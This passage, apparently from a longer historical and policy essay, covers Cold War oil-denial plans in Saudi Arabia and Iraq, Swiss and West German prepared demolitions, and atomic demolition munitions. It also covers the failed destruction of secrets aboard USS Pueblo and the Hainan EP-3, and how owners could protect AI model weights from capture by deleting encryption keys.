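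But a government that knows nothing of a plan may also stop it, as the Iraq Petroleum Company found during the Second World War. Troops working with company staff completed some denial tasks. The company left others until an enemy force seemed about to arrive, and had no troops for them. Iraqi authorities then put guards on the installations and kept the British staff under surveillance, so the remaining tasks were never done. This was the best evidence the planners had about how a host country would behave, and it suggests that secrecy could protect a plan only until the crews started work.

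Secrecy also made it hard to train anybody. As an invented example, if each person who knew the plan had a 1% chance of giving it away in a year, the yearly risk of a leak would be about 5% with five executives and about 63% with 100 trained workers. Britain sent a security officer to Bahrain, with the rank of second secretary, partly to help vet the staff. Vetting lowers the chance that each person will leak the plan, but the total risk still grows with the number of people who know it.

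Aramco reached that point in early 1952. In February the consul general reported that the plans for Saudi Arabia were adequate if kept up to date. In March the company refused to do more work on them, apart from well plugging, unless the Saudi government knew about them. According to the National Security Council's *Seventh Progress Report on NSC 26 Series* (1953), Aramco thought that training in explosives had made disclosure very likely. By 1953 it was also in delicate talks with the Saudis, who wanted a larger share of the benefits from its concession.

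Washington refused to tell the Saudis about the plan because it saw no guarantee that they would keep it secret. Aramco would no longer prepare to use the explosives, and in July 1952 it asked the government to take them and the written plans off its property. The plans could go to the consulate, but the explosives stayed in Aramco's magazines because the Dhahran air base had no room and moving them seemed riskier than leaving them.

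By mid-1953, less than a year and a half after the consul general had approved the plans, the State Department could not assume that they were current or adequate, or that Aramco still had trained technicians to carry them out. In September 1952 the American delegation in London had boasted that nobody had ever perfected such plans so well before a war. That may have been true on paper, but an oil field changes as a company builds new plant, so the plans go out of date unless someone updates them.

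The State Department now wanted the Defense Department to take over much of the planning and the responsibility for carrying it out. The Joint Chiefs saw no need for a larger military role and still thought relying on Aramco's employees was sound, even though Aramco had withdrawn. They offered the use of the air base and suggested calling up a suitable reservist from the company's staff when the time came.

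Keeping the plan secret was defensible in 1949, when it needed only a few executives and some crates. Secrecy made much less sense after March 1952, because the only company able to carry out the Saudi plan would continue only if the Saudis knew about it. Asking the king risked a refusal and a diplomatic crisis. But the plan decayed because no one asked him, and the explosives still in the country could have caused the same crisis.

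### Refineries, wells and nuclear weapons

The plan's two main methods were destroying the surface plant, which the 1948 drafters estimated would take crews a few hours, and plugging the wells, which they estimated would take 30 to 60 days. To plug a well, crews had to move a derrick over it and set a concrete block inside. A plugged well could never produce again, but the oil stayed underground, and the owner could reach it later by drilling a new well.

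The planners wanted the wells plugged mainly to save the oil for later, because a Soviet army driven out of the region might set fire to open wells and drain the reserves. That fear was realistic, since Iraq's army set fire to about 750 wells when it left Kuwait in 1991. Plugging also had a cover story, as Aramco was confident that it could explain the work to the Saudi government as a measure in both their interests, and it continued this part of the planning after it stopped the rest. The companies could therefore prepare fairly openly for plugging, which was slow, but not for the quicker measure, which was the only one they could finish in time.

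British commanders rejected plugging the oil wells in Iraq. Their plans allowed 24 hours for full denial after troops reached each target, and six hours for the most vital parts. Plugging required large gangs of workers and preparations that Iraqi employees would notice. The Soviets could also bring drilling rigs from Iran and sink new wells. The risk of new wells is a strong objection if the aim is to deny the oil, but a weaker one if the aim is to keep it for later.

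NSC 26/2 also ordered a study of radiological measures, which would use radioactive material to make the oil fields uninhabitable without damaging them. Officials rejected the idea as impractical in the desert. Everly and Crumpley report that nobody could transport and deliver such material without irradiating the people involved, and that wind made it difficult to spread evenly.

The nuclear option came from the British, after they lost their staff in Iran. They had planned to send troops to work with Anglo-Iranian Oil Company employees at the company's large refinery in Abadan, but the British left after Iran nationalised the industry in 1951. With neither troops nor plant experts there, bombing was the only method left. British officials thought it would almost certainly cause widespread loss of life. Iran might also have been neutral at the time of the attack. The British asked Washington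 to accept joint responsibility for the effects, but Washington replied that a formal agreement was unnecessary for the time being.

British officials later considered using nuclear weapons in Iran and Iraq if suitable conventional weapons were not available, according to the National Security Archive's *British Plans Envisioned Using Nuclear Weapons as an Option*. Minutes of the British Chiefs of Staff Committee (1956) show interest shifting back to demolition on the ground. Americans were in Iran again, and as their influence grew, it looked increasingly likely that people at the plant could disable it instead of "nuclear bombing". A few dozen people who knew which machines to disable could make it unnecessary to destroy a city, which the British had considered partly because they had lost such people.

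### How the policy lapsed

Planners also came to question the value of destroying the refineries. In December 1953 they drafted a replacement policy, the National Security Council's *Denial and Conservation of Middle East Oil in Event of War* (1953). They now thought it unlikely that the Soviet Union could use the region's oil for general operations outside the area. Japan had found in 1943 and 1944 that captured oil is worth little without the means to move it. The draft therefore gave saving the oil for later use and denying it to Soviet forces in the area priority over general denial. The planners also acknowledged that the United States could no longer make denial plans inside Saudi Arabia, because Aramco would not cooperate without Saudi consent. The Secretary of State was to seek that consent when appropriate. If war came first, military forces would have to carry out the denial, provided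 any were available.

The region also looked easier to defend after Greece and Turkey joined NATO in 1952, because a Soviet army heading for the Gulf would have had to pass through Turkey or leave the Turkish army on its flank. George McGhee, the American official who had pressed for their membership, later said that it "saved the Middle East". He was not a neutral judge, but a better chance of holding the oil weakens the case for preparing to destroy it.

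By 1957 the State Department considered denial by civilian agencies unworkable. The National Security Council's *Protection and Conservation of Middle East Oil Resources and Facilities* (1957) limited denial to direct military action. It gave priority to protecting the installations from sabotage, keeping them in use during a war and conserving the oil for recovery afterwards. Planners still prepared to plug wells, but they now worked with the companies and the local governments, having largely given up the part of the plan that depended on deceiving the hosts. They also expected oil to matter little during the first nuclear exchange of a general war.

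Britain had still not taken over responsibility for oil denial in Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar. American officials had proposed the transfer in September 1952 because most of the employees there were British, and the Joint Chiefs had agreed. But in 1956 the British would not accept it until the two governments settled who would bear the financial and other responsibilities. The 1957 policy only authorised the Secretary of State to keep seeking the transfer.

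Hart believed the plan had ended soon after he left Dhahran in 1951, and his successor told him it was a lousy idea. The later papers show that it lasted much longer, and the National Security Archive traces it at least into the Kennedy administration. It is unclear how the plan formally ended. At some point after 1957, the White House asked whether it should rescind the policy, and State Department staff had to ask colleagues whether the paper still represented American policy and whether any other document did.

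What the host governments knew is also uncertain. Hart returned to Saudi Arabia as ambassador in 1961 and never raised the matter, though he suspected that somebody had told the Saudis. The Soviet Union never invaded the Gulf, so nobody had to ask Aramco's employees for volunteers or test whether 48 hours was long enough.

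## Demolitions kept ready in peacetime in Switzerland and West Germany

Switzerland kept demolitions ready for decades, whereas the American denial plan for Saudi Arabia fell out of date less than eighteen months after an official had judged it adequate. The Swiss system was also much larger, and because it was in their own country, Swiss soldiers did not have to hide their training from a host government. At the system's peak in the 1980s, the Swiss army had prepared at least 2,000 bridges, tunnels, roads and airstrips for demolition. West Germany prepared even more sites but kept the explosives elsewhere. American engineers stationed in West Germany planned to use nuclear charges on some targets.

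Nobody invaded either country, so nobody knows how well these demolitions would have worked. The record is mainly useful for showing what it took to keep them ready year after year.

### From empty chambers to permanent charges

Swiss engineers began preparing roads, bridges and tunnels for demolition in 1859, according to Verein Schweizer Armeemuseum's *Die Wunderwaffen der Schweizer Armee* (2017), which introduces a history of the system by Jürg Trick, a former engineer in the federal fortifications office. The army later prepared airfields and ships too. SHINE's *Switzerland finally gets around to removing Cold War explosives* (2015), an Agence France-Presse report, dates the start to the Second World War, probably because scattered preparations became a national campaign then. From 1940, the army planned to respond to an invasion by withdrawing into the Alps and blowing up the routes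 behind it.

Switzerland's wartime preparations may have helped to deter Germany, though historians disagree about how much. Germany sent coal to Italy by rail through the Swiss Alps and might have lost the tunnels by invading. Similar Dutch preparations in the East Indies did not deter Japan, which could no longer buy the oil it wanted. Germany had more to lose from a demolition because it could already use the Swiss railways without fighting for them.

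After the war the army extended the system, and in 1975 it began the Permanent Explosive Deployment 75 programme, which placed charges more systematically. Swissinfo's *Switzerland to dismantle Cold War defences*, a Financial Times report from 2014, puts the peak at roughly 2,000 structures. The Swiss historian Peter Hug told Agence France-Presse that the peak was between 2,000 and 3,000.

Only some of these structures had explosives inside them. The best official account is the government's reply to questions from Ruth Gonseth, a member of parliament, in the Swiss Federal Council's *Interpellation Gonseth* (1993). Gonseth wrote that the army used to build empty chambers into structures and store the explosives separately, but that according to press reports it had begun to install them permanently. The government confirmed this and said the army had been doing so wherever the construction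 allowed for 16 years, which means since about 1977. A defence ministry spokesman said in 2001 that crews would mine some sites only in wartime. It is unclear how many of the 2,000 fell into each group.

Even where the explosive was in place, the army stored the fuses separately. In NATO's terms, these bridges were in state 1, "safe". A crew still had to bring and connect the fuses, but it did not have to fetch a heavy load of TNT from a depot and pack it into a pier while the enemy approached.

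The Fortress Guard Corps, made up of full-time professionals, looked after the installations. The crews who would have fired them were mostly militia engineers known as miners, who had civilian jobs and trained for a few weeks at a time. The government's reply to Gonseth covers the explosive in some detail but does not mention who could order a crew to fire it. That matters because many of the installations, on the army's own routes into the mountains, would have had to be reserved demolitions.

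### Explosives that stay in a bridge for decades

Gonseth asked how the army knew that the explosive would last as long as the concrete around it. The Federal Council answered that the oldest charges still in use dated from 1946 and were in perfect condition. It said that the procurement service monitored the explosive continuously with special instruments, and that the explosive's storage life was practically unlimited. The service's successor still has a department that studies how military explosives age and predicts how long they will last, according to armasuisse's *Explosives and Ammunition Surveillance* (2023).

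The government was judging its own system, but 47 years of experience with the oldest charges is decent evidence that TNT stays usable for decades. It is weaker evidence that the bridge would have come down, because firing a charge also takes fuses, wiring and a crew that knows the site, and all of these deteriorate faster than TNT. The charges at Chonhar failed even though engineers had recently renewed the explosive.

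Gonseth also worried about accidents, and listed explosions in Swiss ammunition stores at Fort Dailly in 1946, Mitholz in 1947 and the Susten Pass in 1992. The worst known was at Mitholz, where, according to the Swiss federal government's *1051/AA Risikoanalyse* (2018), several large explosions in the underground depot killed nine people, brought down part of the cliff above it and damaged or destroyed several dozen houses. Only part of the stored ammunition exploded, and seventy years later the government was still assessing the danger from the rest.

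The Federal Council replied that those accidents involved old and partly dismantled ammunition, not the safety explosive inside bridges. It knew of no case in which a built-in charge had accidentally destroyed or damaged a structure. It also argued that building the charges in was much safer than storing them nearby. This is plausible, because a depot puts many charges in one place, where a single accident can set off all of them. Somebody also has to move the stored charges to the bridge, probably in a hurry and perhaps at night. A charge locked inside a concrete pier is hard to steal, so the army does not need a guard on every bridge. Ukraine took the charges off its canal bridges because it could not spare the guards.

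Sixteen years without an accident is too short to establish the government's claim that the danger did not exist. If the whole system had averaged one accidental explosion every five years, it would still have had about a 4% chance of getting through sixteen years without one. Verein Schweizer Armeemuseum also mentions a few accidents over the system's history. The two statements are compatible if those accidents happened during handling or training. Neither covers a false firing caused by deception or a mistaken order, and the Swiss system was never tested against these in a real crisis.

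In October 2001, two lorries collided near the southern entrance of the Gotthard road tunnel and started a fire that killed eleven people. The army had an explosives depot near that entrance. Swissinfo's *Army removes explosives from Gotthard tunnel depot* reports that the defence ministry announced the removal of the explosives within about a week of the fire. A spokesman said the depot had never been in danger, both because it was a fair distance from the tunnel and because TNT burns in a fire without exploding. The first reason was stronger, since burning TNT can detonate if the quantity is large or confined.

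The ministry said the removal was part of a general overhaul of Swiss defences, and the army had indeed been clearing sites for ten years. But the timing suggests that the fire at least brought the Gotthard removal forward. About 19,000 vehicles a day used the tunnel, and after the fire the ministry would have found it hard to tell their drivers why the depot should stay.

### Who knew about the charges

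Secrecy about the Swiss demolitions was uneven. According to Verein Schweizer Armeemuseum, foreign officers who visited Switzerland soon asked about them and went home more impressed by Swiss readiness. 99% Invisible's *Self Sabotage* notes that the American journalist John McPhee described the system in a book in the 1980s. People in Switzerland hardly discussed it. This suited the army, because an enemy had to know about the system to be deterred by it but did not need to know where the charges were.

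People who lived near the charges often knew less about them than foreign generals did. The covered wooden bridge between Stein in Switzerland and Bad Säckingen in Germany, a listed monument dating from the thirteenth century, had hundreds of kilograms of TNT in its foundations. The mayor of Stein told Agence France-Presse that everyone knew about the explosives, but not that they were still there. Michael Rohrer, who ran the building authority in Bad Säckingen, told the Financial Times that he had not known about them.

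Rohrer's ignorance could have been a safety problem. The Federal Council said that the army always removed the explosives before anyone rebuilt or demolished a structure, but that works only if the people planning the job tell the army, and an official who does not know about the charges has no reason to tell it. Swiss officials presumably knew more about their own end of the bridge, but the other end was in another country, so Switzerland had a smaller version of the problem that the United States had in Saudi Arabia.

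### West Germany's shafts

West Germany put its prepared obstacles in public roads too, but without explosives in them. *Wie viele Sprengschächte gibt es noch in Niedersachsen?* (Niedersächsischer Landtag, 2013) contains a description of the system that the government of Lower Saxony, a state that bordered East Germany, gave to its parliament. The West German armed forces, the Bundeswehr, built the obstacles across the country from 1958. Most were vertical shafts at important points on the road network, and a smaller number were tubes set into slopes. There were also chambers in bridges and railway structures. In a war, troops would have filled them with explosives to cut the routes that Warsaw Pact forces needed. The members of parliament who requested the information cited a newspaper's figure of more than 6,000 obstacles nationwide by the end of the Cold War.

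From above, a shaft looked like an ordinary manhole, often one of a pair. The explosives were kept in small stores in the countryside, within reach of their obstacles. Specialist engineers called *Wallmeister* looked after the shafts and the stores. Each small team had its own district and kept booklets describing every obstacle in it, so that troops who had never seen the site could load the explosives and fire them.

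The inspections were light, since an empty shaft needs little more than a look under the lid. In 2013 the Wallmeister still checked each remaining structure twice a year. If the same schedule applied to all 6,000 during the Cold War, it meant 12,000 visits a year. An inspector who made three visits a day on 200 days a year would make 600, so about 20 people could have done the work, or 40 in pairs. Guarding and maintaining the explosives took many more people.

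West Germany saved this effort in peacetime by leaving more to do in a crisis. To use invented figures, if 500 crews each needed two hours per shaft to collect explosives, drive there and load it, they would take 24 hours to load 6,000 shafts. If 500 Swiss crews needed half an hour to fit fuses at each of 2,000 structures, they would finish in two hours. Crews would start with the sites nearest the border, so those would be ready much sooner than the last ones, but the enemy would also reach them first.

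A government also has to decide to start loading. People would easily notice soldiers lowering explosives into shafts on a main road, so in a crisis ministers might delay for fear of alarming the public or provoking the other side. Ukraine's ministers were still playing down the danger the day before the 2022 invasion. Troops in West Germany could have prepared quickly once ordered, but the order might have come late. A Swiss crew fitting fuses inside a locked chamber would attract less attention, so the Swiss government could probably have given the order earlier.

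### Atomic demolition munitions

American engineers in West Germany also had atomic demolition munitions. These were nuclear charges that engineers carried to a target and left there, for instance to close a mountain pass with a much larger obstacle than ordinary explosives could make. In the US Army Corps of Engineers' interview collection *Engineer Memoirs*, Richard Kem, who worked with these weapons as a junior and later a senior officer, describes the effort involved.

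Training followed strict laboratory-style procedures. A team could fail a test for wiping a component at the wrong moment or with the wrong kind of tissue. At a field exercise Kem once umpired, a lieutenant whose men had no real tissues anxiously asked him to approve a list of substitutes. Kem told him that they would pass if they put the device in the right place, set it properly and withdrew to the right distance.

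One company in his battalion had the nuclear mission, and the battalion always gave it the best platoon leader. Before an inspection, other units lent it their best trucks, because inspectors would not accept one that leaked grease. The inspections therefore tested a unit that the battalion had assembled for the inspectors. They probably made the weapons safer to handle, but they overstated how well the company would perform with its own trucks and weakened the rest of the battalion.

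The plan for getting the weapons to their targets was also poor. Infantry had to go from the front to the Kaiserslautern area, far to the rear, to provide security while engineers collected a weapon by road. Kem thought it absurd to expect a vehicle to make that journey in time. He persuaded the army to have the corps, the higher headquarters that wanted the weapon used, deliver it to the rear edge of the fighting brigade's area, usually by air. The army then needed fewer weapons because it could send one where it was wanted instead of assigning them to many places beforehand. Inspections fell from 48 weeks a year to about 22.

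Permission to use nuclear weapons had to come from the American president through the military chain of command. For nuclear artillery, the release procedure ended at a battalion or battery, where captains and majors handled it. For demolition munitions, it continued down to the platoon and the team, so the engineers had to train sergeants and junior specialists in it. Kem thought this raised the risk of failure. The army did not change the procedure's content but gave responsibility for it to the combat unit that would use the weapon.

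This made the last step more reliable, but it could not do much to shorten the president's decision. Suppose, using invented figures, that release takes 24 hours, delivery and placement take six, and the enemy advances 40 kilometres a day. The commander must then ask for permission while the enemy is still 50 kilometres from the target. For a pass within 50 kilometres of the border, he would have to ask before the invasion began. The president would have to decide whether to authorize the first use of a nuclear weapon, on an ally's territory, before the war had started. Waiting for better evidence might let the enemy through the pass before the weapon arrived, but agreeing at once might start a nuclear war over an attack that conventional forces could have stopped, or that never came.

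Burying the weapons at their targets in peacetime would have removed the delivery time, but West Germans strongly objected. In December 1964, newspapers reported that General Heinz Trettner, the country's most senior soldier, favoured a belt of nuclear mines along the border with East Germany. After an outcry, the government denied that it planned to lay such mines in peacetime. The objection was reasonable, because the explosions and fallout would have been on German soil, near German towns, and the final decision would have been made in Washington. Weapons buried close to the border would also be among the first an invader could capture, so their owner would be under pressure to use them in the first hours. A buried weapon would still have needed the president's permission, which takes 24 of the 30 hours in the example.

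### How the arrangements compare

| | Swiss permanent charges | West German shafts | Atomic demolition munitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work left after the alarm | Fit and connect the fuses | Fetch the explosives, load them and connect the firing system | Obtain release, deliver the weapon and place it |
| Main danger in peacetime | An accident inside a structure in public use | An accident or theft at an explosives store | Theft of a nuclear weapon |
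| Burden in peacetime | Professional upkeep, monitoring of explosives, militia training | Two short visits to each shaft, plus guarded stores | Inspections in 22 to 48 weeks of the year, plus guards and transport |
| Consent | Swiss government and parliament, with little information for neighbours | West German government, with locations kept secret | American president, for an explosion on German soil |

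The choice between the Swiss and West German arrangements depends mostly on how much warning the owner expects. West Germany's empty shafts cost less and could not be set off by an accident or a mistaken order, but they suited a country that expected several days' warning and had a government willing to act on it. With only a few hours' warning, as in Belgium and the Netherlands in 1940, many of the shafts would still have been empty when the enemy arrived. Switzerland paid more to be ready sooner. It limited the added risk by storing the fuses separately, which was cheap and delayed readiness far less than storing the explosives separately would have.

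Nuclear munitions rate poorly on every row. The army chose them for their power, but that power made the harm from a needless explosion, C in the threshold C / (C + L), so great that only the president could authorise their use. Getting his authorisation could take longer than the enemy would need to reach the target. On many of the same roads, a shaft full of conventional explosives would have created a smaller obstacle but would have been much more likely to create it in time.

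### Taking the systems apart

The first munitions to go were the nuclear ones, which General Bernard Rogers, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, removed in the mid-1980s. Kem believes the main reason was concern that terrorists might get hold of one. Early versions were huge, but by then a soldier could carry one on his back, which made them easier to deliver and to steal. In October 1983 NATO had also decided to withdraw 1,400 nuclear warheads from Europe, and weapons that had to be used early on German soil were obvious candidates for withdrawal.

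Switzerland started removing its charges in 1991 and finished at the end of December 2014, but it kept adding to the system for some years after the removal began. In 1993 the Federal Council expected to cut the number of sites considerably but still build a few new ones to close gaps or cover new roads. The Polish defence magazine Altair reports that the army even prepared the Rhine bridge at Rheinfelden, which opened in 2006, for demolition. It adds that, by unofficial accounts, the army cleared the Rhine bridges last. Altair dates the clearing of the Bad Säckingen bridge to October 2012, but the Financial Times and Agence France-Presse, both reporting close to the event, put it in October 2014.

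An army spokesman told the Financial Times that the work took so long because it was laborious and affected several hundred objects. Altair adds that there were too few specialists. Hug blamed a political system based on consensus and referendums, and said Switzerland kept spending millions of francs on the old doctrine after the Soviet Union collapsed. He probably has a point, since a shortage of specialists explains why removal was slow but not why there were new installations.

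The army ended the system because it judged that the threats had changed and that mobile forces could now do the job as well, with lower maintenance costs. Altair also mentions high upkeep costs, while Verein Schweizer Armeemuseum calls the system relatively cheap. These descriptions can both be true, because the charges cost little compared with the troops who would otherwise have had to delay an invader, but maintaining them brought little benefit once nobody expected an invasion.

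Germany stopped maintaining its obstacles. By 2013 about 100 in Lower Saxony still worked. The Bundeswehr had no completion date for removing them, and did so when a road or bridge needed repairs anyway, or immediately if an obstacle endangered traffic. The state government could not tell the state parliament where the obstacles were, because the Bundeswehr still kept their locations secret. An empty shaft can be left until the next resurfacing, but a charge needs upkeep and specialist attention until it is removed.

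Some former Swiss soldiers told the Financial Times that the army should have left enough in place to rebuild the positions. About ten years after the removal, David Zuberbühler, a member of parliament for the right-wing Swiss People's Party, asked the government whether it had been a mistake, according to World Radio Switzerland's *Should roads and tunnels be mined again?*. He thought the army's planned expansion was a reason to discuss the demolitions again. Swissinfo's *Army considers bringing Switzerland's disused bunkers back into service* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the defence ministry was reassessing its disused bunkers because of tensions in Europe, but that is a separate question from putting explosives back into bridges.

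If the Swiss government wanted the demolitions back, it could copy West Germany and keep prepared chambers with the explosives stored elsewhere. That would be cheaper than restoring the permanent charges and easier to justify after another fire like the one at the Gotthard. TNT is easy to buy, but finding and training the crews would be harder, since the army was already short of specialists while it was removing the charges.

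## Destroying secrets before capture: USS Pueblo, the Hainan aircraft and AI model weights

Ships and aircraft that collect intelligence carry secrets close to the countries they spy on, so their crews have standing orders to destroy those secrets before capture. In January 1968 North Korea seized the American ship USS Pueblo, and in April 2001 a damaged American EP-3 aircraft landed on the Chinese island of Hainan. Both crews had at least 20 minutes to do this, but left much secret material intact. AI model weights are a similar kind of secret. A captor who can copy them has gained almost everything, even if the owner later recovers the building that held them.

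### Twenty to forty minutes aboard the Pueblo

The Pueblo was on its first intelligence patrol when North Korean patrol boats closed in off Wonsan on 23 January. The fullest account of the losses is the *Cryptologic/Cryptographic Damage Assessment* by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. The NSA based it on interviews with the crew after North Korea released them eleven months later. The assessment estimates that the crew had 20 to 40 minutes to destroy secret material. The order to prepare came fairly early, but the order to start came only once the North Koreans opened fire. Men in the interception crew's workroom began five or six minutes before that order reached them.

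The Pueblo's crew could have had more warning. Mobley (2015) explains in *Lessons from the Capture of the USS Pueblo* that the ship's two Korean-language linguists were too out of practice to follow fast radio traffic. Qualified linguists would have understood, 20 minutes before the first shots, that the patrol boats were manoeuvring to fire.

The ship carried nearly 400 documents on signals intelligence (intelligence from intercepted communications and radar) and copies of about 8,000 intelligence messages. To burn the messages alone in 40 minutes, the crew would have needed to burn 200 a minute.

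The Pueblo's crew had very little equipment for destroying its secrets. According to Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Seizure of USS Pueblo (AGER-2)*, the captain had bought an incinerator with money from the crew's welfare fund because the Navy would not pay for one. It stood exposed to enemy fire and burned thick publications slowly, so men burned papers in two or three rubbish bins in a passageway instead. They ran out of weighted bags and filled laundry bags and mattress covers, but threw only one bag overboard. Under Navy rules the water was too shallow for dumping secrets, and men who tried to throw things out of portholes drew fire. Up to eleven men in a cramped room shared a few axes and sledgehammers to smash the equipment. Their blows jammed it in its racks, so they could not pull it out to reach the parts that mattered.

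NSA estimated that North Korea obtained 50 to 80% of the documents, depending on how much torn paper it could piece together. The crew had put only about 5% of the equipment beyond repair. Investigators blamed poor tools, a lack of training and a plan that was either inadequate or unfamiliar to the crew. Station HYPO's *The Cost of Capture* (2025) adds that the investigators faulted Lieutenant Steve Harris, who led the intelligence detachment, for not drilling his men. The criticism is fair, but even a well-drilled crew would probably have lost many documents, because the ship had far more paper than anyone could burn in the time available.

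### Keys that should not have been aboard

The Pueblo's encryption machines needed a key, a secret setting that determined how they scrambled each message. The crew was supposed to carry keys for January to March 1968, but still had those for the previous November and December. The Navy had posted a list authorising their destruction, but the post office returned it undelivered. Under Navy rules, the crew had to destroy old keys by the middle of the following month even without the list. Officials ashore assumed the crew had done this, so after the capture nobody checked what the November and December messages contained. Anyone who had recorded those messages could read them with the captured keys.

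The Pueblo also carried four encryption machines that it could not use because it had no keys for them. The NSA concluded that the most serious cryptographic loss was material the ship did not need. The ship's one-time pads did no such harm, because the crew had destroyed each page after using it and the remaining pages had never protected a message.

The agency thought the captured machines posed little threat, since the Soviet Union would also need keys to read current messages. It did not know that the Walker spy ring had been supplying Moscow with keys since 1967. A few days after the seizure, a North Korean aircraft flew to Moscow with almost 800 pounds (360 kilograms) of cargo, which officials suspected came from the ship, according to the National Security Archive. The spy ring's keys made the machines that the crew failed to destroy much more valuable to the Soviets, and burning every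 key on the Pueblo would not have prevented this.

North Korea also captured the crew, and its specialists questioned the technicians who maintained the encryption machines. NSA estimated that the technicians' explanations saved three to six months of analysis.

### The aircraft at Hainan

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with the EP-3 about 130 kilometres from Hainan. The American aircraft fell about 14,000 feet (4,300 metres) before its pilot fully regained control. It landed at a Chinese military airfield 29 minutes after the collision, and the 24 crew members handed it over about 26 minutes after landing. The US Navy and NSA's *EP-3 Damage Assessment* describes what they did in that time. The public learned of its contents from The Intercept's *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China* (2017).

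The pilot first told the crew to prepare to bail out, then to prepare to ditch in the sea and start destroying secrets, and finally decided to land. The crew began the destruction several minutes after the collision and largely stopped when they strapped themselves in. On the ground they did little except tear up paper. The investigators concluded that the crew had enough time to throw everything sensitive out of the aircraft.

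The aircraft had no shredder, and its only axe was a dull hatchet about 16 inches (40 centimetres) long. Somebody used the metal box holding the encryption keys to batter equipment. The box burst open, and the crew lost time picking up the keys. They also destroyed the pilots' emergency checklists while the pilots were struggling to keep the aircraft flying. Cutting the power to a secure satellite radio erased its stored frequencies, so the crew had no contact with headquarters until an officer recalled the right frequency after landing. The defenders of Balikpapan had lost their telephones in much the same way.

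Only one crew member had taken part in a destruction drill in flight. Fifteen had learned the procedures without practising them, and eight had no training. Their squadron's rules required at least one drill per deployment. The written plan was aboard, with a checklist for each person, but nobody consulted it. The crew had often practised preparing to bail out, however, and did that well. This is good evidence for the value of drills, because the same people did both tasks in the same damaged aircraft.

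Many of the crew also lacked the information they needed to set priorities. Under the squadron's plan, the crew was to destroy secrets before landing in hostile territory or ditching in water less than 6,000 feet deep, but to let them sink in deeper water. The officer responsible for communications intelligence expected to ditch and decided to keep the material aboard, so the operators packed it into a cabinet. Helmets and engine noise made announcements hard to hear, and the officer who knew about the landing did not pass the news on. Several people thought the crew should throw the material out of the hatch but did not object. The mission commander later left the aircraft assuming, without checking, that the crew had destroyed everything.

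A laptop full of signal-analysis software was undamaged when the Chinese boarded the aircraft at Hainan. The crew had thrown another computer to the floor, but when investigators repeated this in a laboratory, the hard drive survived. China probably copied both machines' drives before eventually returning the machines with the drives shattered.

As on the Pueblo, much of the material lost on the Hainan aircraft did not need to be aboard. The crew carried notes on Russia, India and the Persian Gulf, and the software included source code that nobody needed in flight. The crew's inventory was so incomplete that investigators learned of some documents only after recovering the aircraft.

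### Equipment designed to be captured

The aircraft's encryption fared much better. The crew threw out about 95% of the keys and codebooks and erased the keys from the 16 encryption devices left aboard. They tore up the remaining paper keys by hand, but American experts showed that such pieces could be reassembled. Within 15 hours, however, the NSA had replaced every key at risk except one for the Global Positioning System, which had 250,000 users and took until 12 April to replace.

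After the loss of the Pueblo, the NSA's director, General Carter, told Congress that the agency designed its encryption equipment assuming that an enemy would get hold of some of it, according to NSA's *Post Incident Reviews and Damage Assessment*. The equipment's security depended on keys that changed at least once a day. The agency had no such safeguard for intelligence material, which it expected crews either to protect or to destroy.

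The US Navy and NSA named poor training as the primary cause of the losses in 2001. But the same crew handled the encryption equipment, and the damage there was low. It helped that keys are small and easy to throw out of a hatch, but the design probably mattered at least as much as the training. The investigators recommended encrypting intelligence data so that a crew would no longer have to smash computers.

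### Deleting a key instead of a model

The weights of a leading AI model take up terabytes of storage. Their owner can protect them in much the same way as an encrypted message:

1. The owner generates a random key, often 128 or 256 bits long.
2. Software uses the key to scramble the weights, and the data centre's drives store only the scrambled version.
3. A separate protected device holds the key and releases it only to approved machines that need to load the model.
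4. In an emergency, the device overwrites the key. The drives still hold the whole scrambled file, but nobody can turn it back into weights.

A captor would then have to guess the key. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a computer that tried a billion billion of them every second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. A device can also overwrite a key in a fraction of a second, whereas a drive that writes 500 megabytes a second would take more than an hour to overwrite two terabytes, longer than either crew had.

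The method works only if nobody has ever stored the weights on those drives unencrypted and no other copy of the key exists. The EP-3's computers probably still held fragments of files that the crew had deleted earlier without overwriting them. An old, unencrypted version of a model could survive on a drive in the same way.

The NSA's practice of changing keys daily does not work as well for model weights. A new key protects future messages, and old tactical reports soon lose their value. A model's weights stay the same, so a thief who copied the encrypted file last month and obtains the old key today has a working model. The stolen model loses its value only as newer models overtake it.

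### Weights in working memory

Deleting the encryption key does nothing to a model that is already running. In practice, chips compute with decrypted numbers, so the weights sit in their memory in readable form. The model will keep answering questions until someone stops it or the machines lose power, and captors who seize the building before then may be able to copy the weights. Memory can also keep its contents briefly after the power goes off. An emergency procedure therefore has to clear the chips' memory as well as delete the key.

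A RAND study of how to protect weights from theft (2024) recommends confidential computing, which uses features built into the chip to protect data while the chip works on it. The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that this was the next step, but it wasn't ready for production use in mid-2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard written with security staff from AI companies, goes further. It is meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states, and would have weights decrypted only inside the AI chip, with the chip's cores and memory protected against tampering.

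Current chips fall short of this. Thiergart and colleagues point out that some protections in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor, and that commercial chips are not designed to resist physical attack. This is a serious gap if a data centre is captured, because the attacker has physical access to the chips and plenty of time.

A device can also erase its keys automatically when someone opens it. The draft standard requires network encryptors that meet a US government specification under which opening a cover erases the keys. Automatic erasure is useful in a capture because it works even if armed men have removed the staff. A careless technician can trigger it too, so the owner needs a way to restore the keys from elsewhere.

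Thiergart and colleagues also want two people to authorise critical operations on the most sensitive models. That makes sense for copying weights, but for emergency deletion it would let one captured or frightened employee block the order, just as the failure of either of two firing circuits can prevent an explosion if both are required.

### Other copies

RAND warns that weights remain open to theft if a less secure copy exists, however well the owner protects the rest. A popular model may run in many data centres, and backups and licensees may hold more copies. Suppose an owner is ordered to delete ten copies in an emergency, and each deletion has a 95% chance of success. If failures are independent, the chance of deleting all ten is only about 60%. Owners can improve those odds by keeping fewer copies and an accurate list of them, which neither crew had done with its documents.

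For a captured data centre, though, copies elsewhere are an advantage. The owner wants to deny the captors the copy in that building and can reload the model later from another site, so a needless deletion means only some lost service and the work of reloading. The threshold for acting is C / (C + L), where C is the harm from a needless deletion and L is the harm from losing the weights to a captor. Suppose L is 99 and C is 0.1. The owner should then delete once the chance of a real capture passes about 0.1%. If the building held the only copy and C were 11, the threshold would be 10%. With a secure backup, the owner can therefore authorise a night-shift supervisor to delete the key, since a mistake would do little harm.

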